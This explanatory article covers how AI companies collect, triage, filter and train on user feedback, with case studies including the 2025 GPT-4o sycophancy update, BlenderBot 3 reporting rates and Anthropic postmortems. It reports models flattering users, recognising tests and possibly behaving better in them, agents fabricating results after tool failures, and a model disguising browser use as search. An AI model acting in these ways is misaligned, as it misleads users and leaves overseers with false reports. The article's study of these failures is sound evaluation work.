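# User feedback pipelines: finding AI failures after release and retraining on filtered reports

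## What a user feedback pipeline is

A user feedback pipeline is the series of steps that leads from a user's reaction to an AI system to a decision about the model. The reaction may be a click on a thumbs-down icon, a written complaint, or a rephrased question. The decision may be to retrain the model, add a test, or change nothing. Companies build these pipelines because testers can check only the questions they think of before release, and users ask others. The practice is common but not universal. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* and found that 8 gave users no way to send feedback about those features.

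Companies search the feedback for failures that testing missed and train later versions of the model on it. Microsoft advises product designers to use the same ratings for both purposes. A single accurate complaint can reveal a dangerous fault, but training needs many judgements, most of which must be right.

### A pharmacist's report

The following example is invented, except for the two medicines. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, and patients take it on a fixed schedule. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that eases itching and anxiety. In one month, a thousand people ask a general-purpose assistant what hydralazine does and whether they may skip a dose. The assistant confuses the two names and answers, fluently and confidently, that the drug relieves itching and that patients can safely skip it on good days.

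Most of the thousand users are satisfied, because they asked about something they didn't know and can't tell that the answer is wrong. Fifty of them rate it, 46 with a thumbs up and 4 with a thumbs down. Three of the four give no reason. The fourth picks "inaccurate" from a menu and writes: "I am a pharmacist. This describes hydroxyzine. Hydralazine is for blood pressure and patients should not skip it."

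Errors of this sort appeared in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, which compared ChatGPT's answers about inflammatory bowel disease with those of medical experts. Patients could not distinguish the chatbot's accuracy from the experts'. In a few answers, ChatGPT mistook the names of common drugs for the scientific names of mosquitoes, and it did not acknowledge the mistake when questioned further. Current models are much stronger, so the study is evidence that such errors can occur and go unnoticed by patients, but it does not show how often they occur today.

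### Kinds of signal

A rating is a one-click judgement of an output. Its main merit is that it takes the user almost no effort, but it gives the developer very little information. The three bare thumbs-down in the example could mean that the answer was wrong, too long or slow to arrive. A thumbs-up shows that the user liked the answer, but the answer may still be false. It can also be unclear what is being rated. When Frik and colleagues tested a feedback form with 13 eBay users, the users disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the content just generated or to the whole feature.

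Many products follow the click with a menu of reasons. The chosen reason lets the company send the complaint to the right team, but only if the menu includes one that fits. All the menus that Frik and colleagues examined covered output quality, such as relevance and accuracy, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some of the eBay users who had to report a serious harm first looked for a reporting link or customer support instead of using the thumbs. The pharmacist might well have done the same, so a company that watches only its ratings could miss the complaint.

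In free text, a user can name the fault and supply the correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much this helps in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts and asked two models to improve the results, with and without a comment from a simulated user. The comments ranged from a bare statement that the answer was wrong to a full correction. The smaller model repaired 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with it, while the larger model repaired 86.3% and 95.6%. But many real comments express a personal wish and don't identify a fault in the model, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone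 who asks the same question.

Some products show two answers and ask which is better. The choice shows which answer the user prefers, but not whether either is right. If both answers describe hydroxyzine by mistake, the user picks the better-written one. The choices can also be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

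Implicit feedback is approval or disapproval that the company infers from what the user says or does next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) includes rephrased requests, corrections, requests for missing detail and praise among its forms. Typing "no, that's wrong" into the chat is also implicit feedback, because the user is addressing the assistant and not the company. Such signals are plentiful but easy to misread. In one of the two chat collections that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the prompts behind positive feedback were attempts to get the model past its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. Physical behaviour also carries some information. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers as they read answers. Using these data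 raised a preference-prediction model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Silence is harder to interpret, because satisfied users and users who have given up both close the window.

### From report to decision

The first stage is capture. SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, an entry in a catalogue of machine-learning engineering practices, recommends storing the user's signal with the original input and output, the time and the session context, in a form that lets engineers link each item to a model version. Without these records, nobody could later reproduce what the pharmacist saw. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's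 identity before use, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Removing that link protects the pharmacist's privacy, but it also means that a reviewer may learn the sender's profession only because the pharmacist mentioned it.

Next, staff or software triage incoming reports by subject, severity and credibility to decide which to examine first. In the example, the report arrives among complaints about slow replies and bad jokes. It goes near the top because it concerns a medicine, identifies a specific error and comes from someone with relevant expertise. Few reports are this helpful. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that user feedback is sparse and self-selected, and that users rarely explain why something failed.

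A report at the top of the queue may still be wrong, so a reviewer has to confirm it. The reviewer asks the assistant the question twenty times, since outputs vary from run to run, and checks the answers against a drug reference. All twenty describe hydroxyzine. The reviewer then tries other pairs of similar names to see how widespread the error is. The reviewer also looks for the cause, which users can seldom see. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from NVInfo AI, NVIDIA's internal assistant for more than 30,000 employees. An employee asked about vacation days in Canada and got no answer. The assistant had access to the policy, but its router, the component that picks a source for each question, had sent the query to a calendar of public holidays.

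Filtering decides which feedback is used for training. A filter is a rule or a model that keeps, corrects, gives less weight to or drops each piece of feedback. The customer-support pipeline in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), for instance, combines thresholds on review scores with a language model that acts as a judge. A filter that scores feedback by agreement among users could reject the pharmacist's report, because 46 users approved and only 4 did not. In the example, the reviewer's confirmation is attached to the report, and the filter keeps the report. It also keeps the 46 approving ratings, unless someone connects them with the same error.

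The confirmed report now has several uses. The quickest may be a fix made without changing the model, such as making the assistant look up every medicine name in a reference before answering. FLARE, the system in *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026), takes a similar approach, turning written comments into short factual statements and keeping them in a structured knowledge store. The hydralazine question can also become a regression test, a stored case that every new version must pass. Anthropic recommends converting user-reported failures into test cases and expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression tests.

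The remaining use is in a training set. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs come closer to those examples. Here the example would be the hydralazine question with a correct answer. Shukla and colleagues fine-tuned a small model as the new router for NVInfo AI, using part of a set of 685 examples, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 14% to 96%. The router it replaced was almost ten times larger and had also scored 96%, so the gain was in speed and cost. A retrained model should then be released cautiously. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines* calls for a full evaluation before any new version goes live and an automatic way to return to the old one.

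### Warnings and training data

A report used as a warning only has to give someone a reason to look. Suppose a thousand reports arrive and one is both true and serious. At two minutes each, a reviewer can read them all in about 33 hours, which is time worth spending to discover that an assistant tells patients to skip their blood-pressure tablets.

Drug safety offers a parallel. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre maintains the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. Its *General information on signals in WHO Pharmaceuticals Newsletter* describes a signal as an uncertain, preliminary hypothesis that usually needs more than one report, depending on how serious the event is and how good the information is. Fewer reports can often be enough for an AI system, because a reviewer can put the same question to the assistant again within a minute, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a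 patient's illness to see whether the drug caused it.

Data used for training has to meet a higher standard. Developers often begin with a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how people would judge an output. They can then use its scores in place of human judgement on far more outputs than people could read. In preference tuning, which can be done with or without a reward model, developers train the assistant further to make well-rated outputs more likely and badly rated ones less likely. If they use the fifty hydralazine ratings unchanged, 46 of them reward an answer about the wrong medicine. The reward model learns to give a confident account of hydroxyzine a high score, tuning makes that account more common, and the pharmacist's objection counts as only one label in fifty.

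Engineers call wrong labels in training data label noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates of its share in public preference datasets that range from minor to nearly 50%. It is less clear how much noise a reward model can tolerate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), one stayed competitive on two benchmarks after the researchers corrupted a random 25% of its training labels. Wu ran a similar experiment and measured the margin by which a reward model scores preferred answers above rejected ones. Wrong labels in one-sixth to one-third of the pairs, depending on the model, cut that margin in half. Accuracy, which only counts how often the preferred answer scores higher, fell by less than one percentage point when a tenth of the labels were wrong. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks in *Beyond Binary Preferences* also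 measure accuracy and could miss a shrinking margin. Wu also found that it matters which pairs are mislabeled. At an error rate of 30%, wrong labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while the same number on clear-cut pairs left it largely intact.

The hydralazine ratings are worse than random noise. Random errors tend to cancel out as data accumulate, but these users all err in the same direction for the same reason, so more ratings add more of the same error. Kongsilp (2026) simulated this in *Learning through Discernment*. Small language models worked as customer-service agents and trained each night on the conversations that a separate model classified as ending with the customer's approval. The customers, played by another model, could not see the database that showed whether their request had gone through. Of the 232 conversations the larger agent learned from, only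 47 had succeeded; in most of the others, the customer had sincerely thanked it for a failure. After 30 days, its success rate on airline tasks had fallen from 25% to 2%, while agents that learned only from verified successes ended at 35%. The experiment used very small models and three runs per condition, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large commercial systems, but the mechanism requires only that users cannot check the result.

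The two uses need different things from a filter, which precision and recall measure. Precision is the share of the items a filter picks out that are what it was looking for. Recall is the share of all such items that it finds. When Liu and colleagues had a language model search fully labelled conversations for feedback, its precision was 61% and its recall 36%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback. A team looking for warnings cares most about recall, because a missed report may be the pharmacist's, while a team assembling training data needs precision. At NVIDIA, a model acting as judge flagged 140 queries as sent to the wrong source, and 32 of them were, a precision of 23%. The flags are useful as warnings, since the 108 false alarms only take time to dismiss. But if Shukla and colleagues had trained the router on all 140 as corrections, more than three-quarters of them would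 have been wrong.

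## What user reports reveal that testing misses, and what they leave out

The main argument for collecting user reports is that users find failures before the developer does. This assumes four things: real use differs from testing, so some failures appear only after release; users notice those failures; users report them; and the developer recognises the reports as evidence of a fault. All four must hold for the same failure, so the losses multiply. If users notice one failure in ten and report one in ten of those, they report only one in a hundred. The evidence that real use differs from testing is strong. Noticing, reporting and recognition are much less reliable, especially for some kinds of failure.

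### Real use differs from tests

Some failures escape testing because they are rare. Suppose a model answers 10,000 test questions without a dangerous error. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.03%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.03%. In a product that handles 100 million messages a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. A fault that occurs once in a million answers has about a 1% chance of appearing in the same test, but users would encounter it about 100 times a day.

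In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test question produces a bad behaviour, which may be tiny but not zero, where an ordinary test would record a single pass or fail. The largest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as questions are added, so they could extend the trend to a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The method helps with rare failures only if developers have already thought of them and defined the behaviour to measure, and it assumes that test questions resemble real ones.

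Tests often fail to show how a model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes standard tests as too narrow and deliberately skewed towards difficult cases. Models can also recognise them. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every category of test and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A model that can tell the difference may behave better in tests than it does after release.

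Williams and colleagues propose testing a new model before release by replaying conversations that users had with an earlier one. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed substantially from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Replay can therefore find some problems that companies would otherwise leave users to discover, but it can also miss rare ones. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, and misbehaviour near that rate could still occur about 3,000 times a day in a product with 100 million daily messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations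 would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Replaying old conversations also can't show what people will attempt with a new model's abilities.

Users also have an advantage over testers because they know their own circumstances. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) introduced the term in its title for a process in which ordinary users detect, investigate and discuss harmful behaviour in the systems they use, and argued that they can do this whether or not they understand the algorithm. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), expert audits often miss serious problems that users detect quickly after release. Some harmful behaviour arises only in a particular setting, and some looks harmful only to people who know that setting. Comparing notes also helps users see whether an odd answer is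 an accident or part of a pattern.

Companies and researchers have tried to organise this work. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an event at the DEF CON hacker conference where more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others, and a tool called WeAudit that lets users examine image generators, report what they find, and discuss and verify one another's findings. Organised auditing of generative systems has two known limits. No fixed group of auditors can cover everything people might type, and participants have to invent harmful requests, which burdens them more than reviewing existing material. Everyday use avoids both problems because people bring their own questions, but they are trying to get something done, and nobody has asked them to look for faults.

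### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users exposing a failure after release is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers developed several changes separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and then combined them. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, a form of preference tuning in which several reward signals score each answer. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

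The update did well in most of the checks before launch. Results were generally good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which the company gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that staff called this version HH, and that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

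Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that HH felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and employees set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, meaning its tendency to flatter and agree at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. HH's numbers were good, and the company launched it despite the staff's doubts.

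The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising them excessively and calling them geniuses. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

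OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on them probably amplified the shift. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own and that each may have contributed. Its shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examining HH found that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

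Complaints from users exposed the flattery and got the update withdrawn within days, but earlier data from users had contributed to the problem. User ratings had helped produce the flattery. Some testers noticed it before release, but OpenAI gave more weight to user data, including an A/B test in which users preferred the update. One likely reason the complaints contradicted the earlier data is that preferences change with repeated use. A person may prefer the warmer of two answers today and be tired of the warmth by the fiftieth, and OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions change over time.

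The complaints also removed less of ChatGPT's sycophancy than they seemed to. The blatant flattery lasted a few days, but a milder form remained in use for months. OpenAI had restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had included among the updates he called too sycophantic. The company made it the default again to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. These emails were early warnings, but the senders weren't complaining. At that time OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations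 with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They don't establish how many of these crises the chatbot caused.

### What users notice

Some users are good at detecting sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. The easiest clue was the wording, such as answers that opened with "Perfect" or "Fantastic". Other users tested the model deliberately. One, who was building a startup, proposed deliberately flawed business ideas, and the model endorsed them all. Others asked rival models the same question, or checked the answer against books and search engines. Some noticed that the model reversed its position when they reworded the question.

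All of these methods except spotting the praise take knowledge, effort or prior suspicion. The study also can't show what share of users detect sycophancy, because people who never noticed it had no reason to post about it. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested people with less expertise. They asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs. Each student worked once with a chatbot that endorsed mistaken beliefs and once with a chatbot that corrected them. The students performed significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The study was small, but the students had a better chance of noticing sycophancy than most users do, because they could compare the two chatbots directly.

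Other failures are invisible even to expert users. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as databases, file systems and web browsers. Suppose a manager asks an agent for last month's sales, the database returns only some of the records, and the agent presents the partial total as the answer. The manager sees only a plausible number. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that between 6% and 26% of the runs in which a tool malfunctioned ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. The agent typically accepted the bad data when it first received it, before it had retried anything or drifted from its task.

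*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a similar range. In 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the instructions, agents asserted a value that the tool hadn't returned or invented a reason for not giving one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated that something had gone wrong. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions that named a failure state it could report reduced the dishonesty by an order of magnitude. So the problem can be easy to fix, but users are unlikely to be the ones who reveal it.

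Beginning with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A user who gets a correct sum has little reason to ask how the model calculated it, but Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught this "calculator hacking", as they call it, before release. In GPT-5.4 it occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 responses, 21 times as often as their replay had predicted. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay and the real product.

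Users may also see a failure and like it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no added instructions and with instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. When they repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 81.9% in the accuracy-first version, 59.6% with no added instructions and 8.7% in the strongly sycophantic version. In separate studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions and 198 used one for advice on their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

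Participants gave the lowest ratings to the version most willing to disagree, but neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model, so the ratings don't show that people wanted extra flattery. The accuracy figures come from factual questions, while participants discussed matters of opinion or worked on emails, so they weren't knowingly choosing false answers over true ones. Even so, a company that judged the four versions by satisfaction would have ranked the most accurate one last. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with similar results, in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased.

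People tolerate sycophancy only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed people answers with five degrees of validation and found that trust and perceived competence rose at first, then fell as the validation became excessive. People's reactions also depend on the kind of sycophancy. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants read conversations and rated the chatbot. They tended to view excited chatbots favourably and obsequious ones unfavourably, but the results for uncritical agreement were ambiguous. If people react to real products in the same way, complaints will expose fawning long before they expose a habit of agreeing too readily. That would fit the case of GPT-4o, where users revolted against the version known as HH but many went on using the one known as GG.

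Some users recognise sycophancy and value it. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% expressed negative ones. These figures are rough because they come from matching words against lists. Several of the approving users were dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health and described the validation as support. It is hard to say whether they were wrong. Developers receive both thanks and complaints about the same behaviour, and can't tell from the numbers alone whether it is a fault.

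Finally, user reports can miss harm to people other than the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises experiments on personal conflicts in which sycophantic AI made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The friend or partner on the other side is also harmed but never sees the conversation. Misuse is the extreme case, because a user who asks for harmful instructions and gets them has no reason to complain. One behaviour that Jones and colleagues tried to forecast, for example, was giving instructions for making chlorine gas.

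*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) objects more generally to relying on users as auditors. Existing methods find harms that people experience as unpleasant and can describe, but they can miss harms that emerge from how a person interacts with a personalised system. To find those harms, a company has to examine conversations that nobody reported. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of its users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It could hardly have got this figure from complaints, because someone who is delusional is unlikely to report that the chatbot is reinforcing the delusion.

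### How often users report

Companies rarely publish reporting rates, so the figures from BlenderBot 3 are unusually useful. Meta put this experimental chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give its messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) warned at the outset, in *BlenderBot 3*, that users might not be invested enough to give adequate feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They found that 31% of users gave at least one rating and 19% of conversations contained one, but users liked only 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked about 2.2%.

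Xu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages, with three people judging each one and the majority deciding. Their judgments can be used to estimate how much users left unreported. The crowdworkers considered 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, while users had marked only 0.1% that way. The crowdworkers also reviewed the messages that users had marked and judged 45.8% of them to be good. Users caught about one in eleven inappropriate messages if every report counts as correct, and about one in twenty if only the other 54.2% do.

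The rate differed greatly between kinds of conversation. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which usually meant the user was being offensive or trying to provoke the bot. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each group.

| Conversations | Bot messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | Bot messages that users marked inappropriate | Share of marked messages that crowdworkers judged bad | Estimated share of inappropriate messages reported |
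|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.1% | 0.10% | 54% | 5% |
| Standard | 0.59% | 0.10% | 56% | 9% |
| Adversarial | 2.4% | 0.10% | 50% | 2% |

Inappropriate messages were four times as common in adversarial conversations as in others, but users reported messages as inappropriate at almost the same rate in both. Many users in the adversarial conversations were probably trying to get such messages and didn't want to report them. A company that relied only on user reports would conclude that the two kinds of conversation were equally safe.

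These estimates are rough. The 1.1% figure comes from around 6,000 bot messages, fewer than a hundred of which were inappropriate. Crowdworkers can also be wrong, and a user who took offence at a remark may have understood it better than the three crowdworkers who judged it. The 54% includes messages that the crowdworkers considered bad for other reasons, such as being off topic, which makes the estimated reporting rate slightly too high. BlenderBot 3 was also a free experiment that people visited largely out of curiosity. People who rely on an assistant for work might report more faults, or might be too busy to report any.

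The lack of a rating was a poor sign that a user was satisfied. Crowdworkers judged 82.5% of the unrated messages to be good, slightly below the 89.7% for messages that users had liked. The other 17.5% were bad, and if that rate holds for all 2.6 million unrated messages, about 460,000 bad messages drew no reaction.

Many people who notice a fault deal with it themselves. About 8% of the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues examined concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. Other users learned to skip over the compliments, moved to a rival product or stopped consulting AI about personal matters. Users can do all of this without telling the developer about the fault. These workarounds also remove evidence from the product, because users who have told the model to be critical no longer receive the flattery, and those who have left no longer rate anything. The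 people who go to this trouble are probably among those best able to describe the fault.

Drug safety has a longer record of measuring under-reporting. Researchers can compare the number of suspected side effects that doctors and patients report with the number that hospitals or general practices find by systematic monitoring. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites research that put under-reporting as high as 94%. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that only 5% to 10% of side effects are reported, but notes that the true extent is unknown. These figures resemble the BlenderBot estimate, but that may be a coincidence, because filling in a form about a patient is very different from clicking a thumb icon.

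Severe cases can go unreported even when trained professionals see the patient. In an Australian hospital study, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. But in Canada, only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, were reported to the national monitoring programme over six years.

Reporting rates also change for reasons unrelated to the number of failures. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists several for medicines, including the severity and familiarity of the reaction, the newness of the drug, who is reporting and media coverage. It adds that nobody can separate their effects. The same applies to AI products. After a week of news about flattering chatbots, more users will recognise flattery and complain about it, even if the model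 hasn't changed. If complaints later fall, the fault may have gone or people may have got used to it.

User reports can warn a company about a rare fault even when users report few of the cases. In a product with 100 million messages a day, a fault that occurs once in a million answers will appear about 100 times a day. If users report 5% of those cases, the company receives five reports a day about a fault that 10,000 tests would almost certainly have missed. But if users also dislike 2.2% of all answers, as they did with BlenderBot 3, those five reports will be mixed in with 2.2 million others.

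### Whether the developer recognises the report

Some user reports get lost, and others reach the right people, who mistake them for ordinary complaints. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The users were right, because a routing error had been sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different purpose since August 5. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26.

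The pattern of complaints was confusing because once the system had sent a user's message to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's next messages there too. Some people had a terrible experience while others saw nothing wrong. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error much more common, and at the worst hour the error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Complaints jumped, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the change.

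Anthropic's evaluations weren't sensitive enough to catch the misrouting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The problem wasn't too rare to detect, since at a rate of 0.8%, a random sample of 10,000 live requests would have included about 80 misrouted ones. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

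Something similar happened the following spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. In March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Later that month, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but the tool mistakenly kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. In April, a new instruction to keep answers short made Claude's code worse. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

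Anthropic's own checks missed all of these problems at first. The bug in clearing old reasoning passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. The instruction about short answers showed no problems in weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure. The company credited the solution to users who had sent details through the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Engineers can run an example that fails every time against successive versions until they find the change responsible, while a complaint that Claude seems less intelligent gives them almost nothing to test.

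A report may also describe only part of the fault. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to include those words, and they found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The total still seemed small, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a larger increase, and a second analysis found that 66.7% of the mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that accounted for only 2.5% of responses. A reward signal used to train that personality had favoured metaphors about such creatures. The fault became clear only when someone counted the word across many conversations, because a single goblin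 was harmless, might even be charming, and wouldn't have justified an urgent report.

A user report can be true without showing what kind of fault caused the problem. The goblins came from training, and OpenAI removed the reward responsible. One of the faults at Anthropic in August 2025 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Users who reported these answers or gave them a thumbs-down were right, but the characters came from a misconfigured server, so training the model on those ratings would not have fixed the fault.

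## How reports are received, sorted and checked

A report is useful only if it reaches someone who can find and correct the fault. Before that, staff and software have to attach the conversation to each report, merge duplicates, group the reports by theme, rank them and reproduce the failure. A serious report can get lost at any of these steps.

### Collecting and grouping

The first step is to attach the conversation and the exact configuration that produced it to the report. A model's name isn't enough, because a model like Claude comes in several families and versions, runs with or without extended thinking, and is available on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside other companies' products. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults. Developers told them that they need the model, the version, the access channel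 and the location, since laws differ between places. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. Users often can't supply these details because online products rarely show which version is running. A feedback button inside the product can record them automatically, but an emailed complaint usually lacks them.

Merging duplicates saves reviewers from reading the same complaint repeatedly. Software can do this by turning each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and joining reports whose numbers are close. The merged entry should keep the number of reports and every original text, because one report may contain a detail that the others lack. Similar complaints can also have different causes. When Claude users complained of a general decline in August 2025, three separate faults were responsible.

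Next, the company sorts the reports by theme and sends each group to a suitable team. Fixed categories make this quick, but a report of a new kind of harm fits none of them and may end up under "other" with jokes and spam. Categories also differ between organisations. Longpre and colleagues found that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had developed its own classification of AI harms, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, used another. Reports sorted under one scheme are hard to convert to the other.

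### Ranking by number of complaints

Companies can't investigate everything at once. Starting with the largest group of reports is the simplest way to choose but a dangerous one, as the table shows. It uses invented numbers for one week of complaints about an imaginary assistant. Dividing the number of reports of a fault by the share of affected users who report it gives an estimate of how many people the fault affected. Multiplying that estimate by the harm to each person gives the total harm, in points, where one point is a minor annoyance.

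| Complaint | Reports | Share of affected users who report | Estimated users affected | Harm to each user | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow answers | 6,000 | 5% | 120,000 | 1 | 120,000 |
| Code that doesn't run | 900 | 3% | 30,000 | 5 | 150,000 |
| Advice to skip a blood-pressure medicine | 2 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |

A team that ranks problems by number of reports starts with slow answers and may never get to wrong advice about medicine, although the wrong advice causes most of the harm. The wrong advice gets few reports because it affects fewer people and because patients, who would notice a slow answer, can't tell that the advice is wrong.

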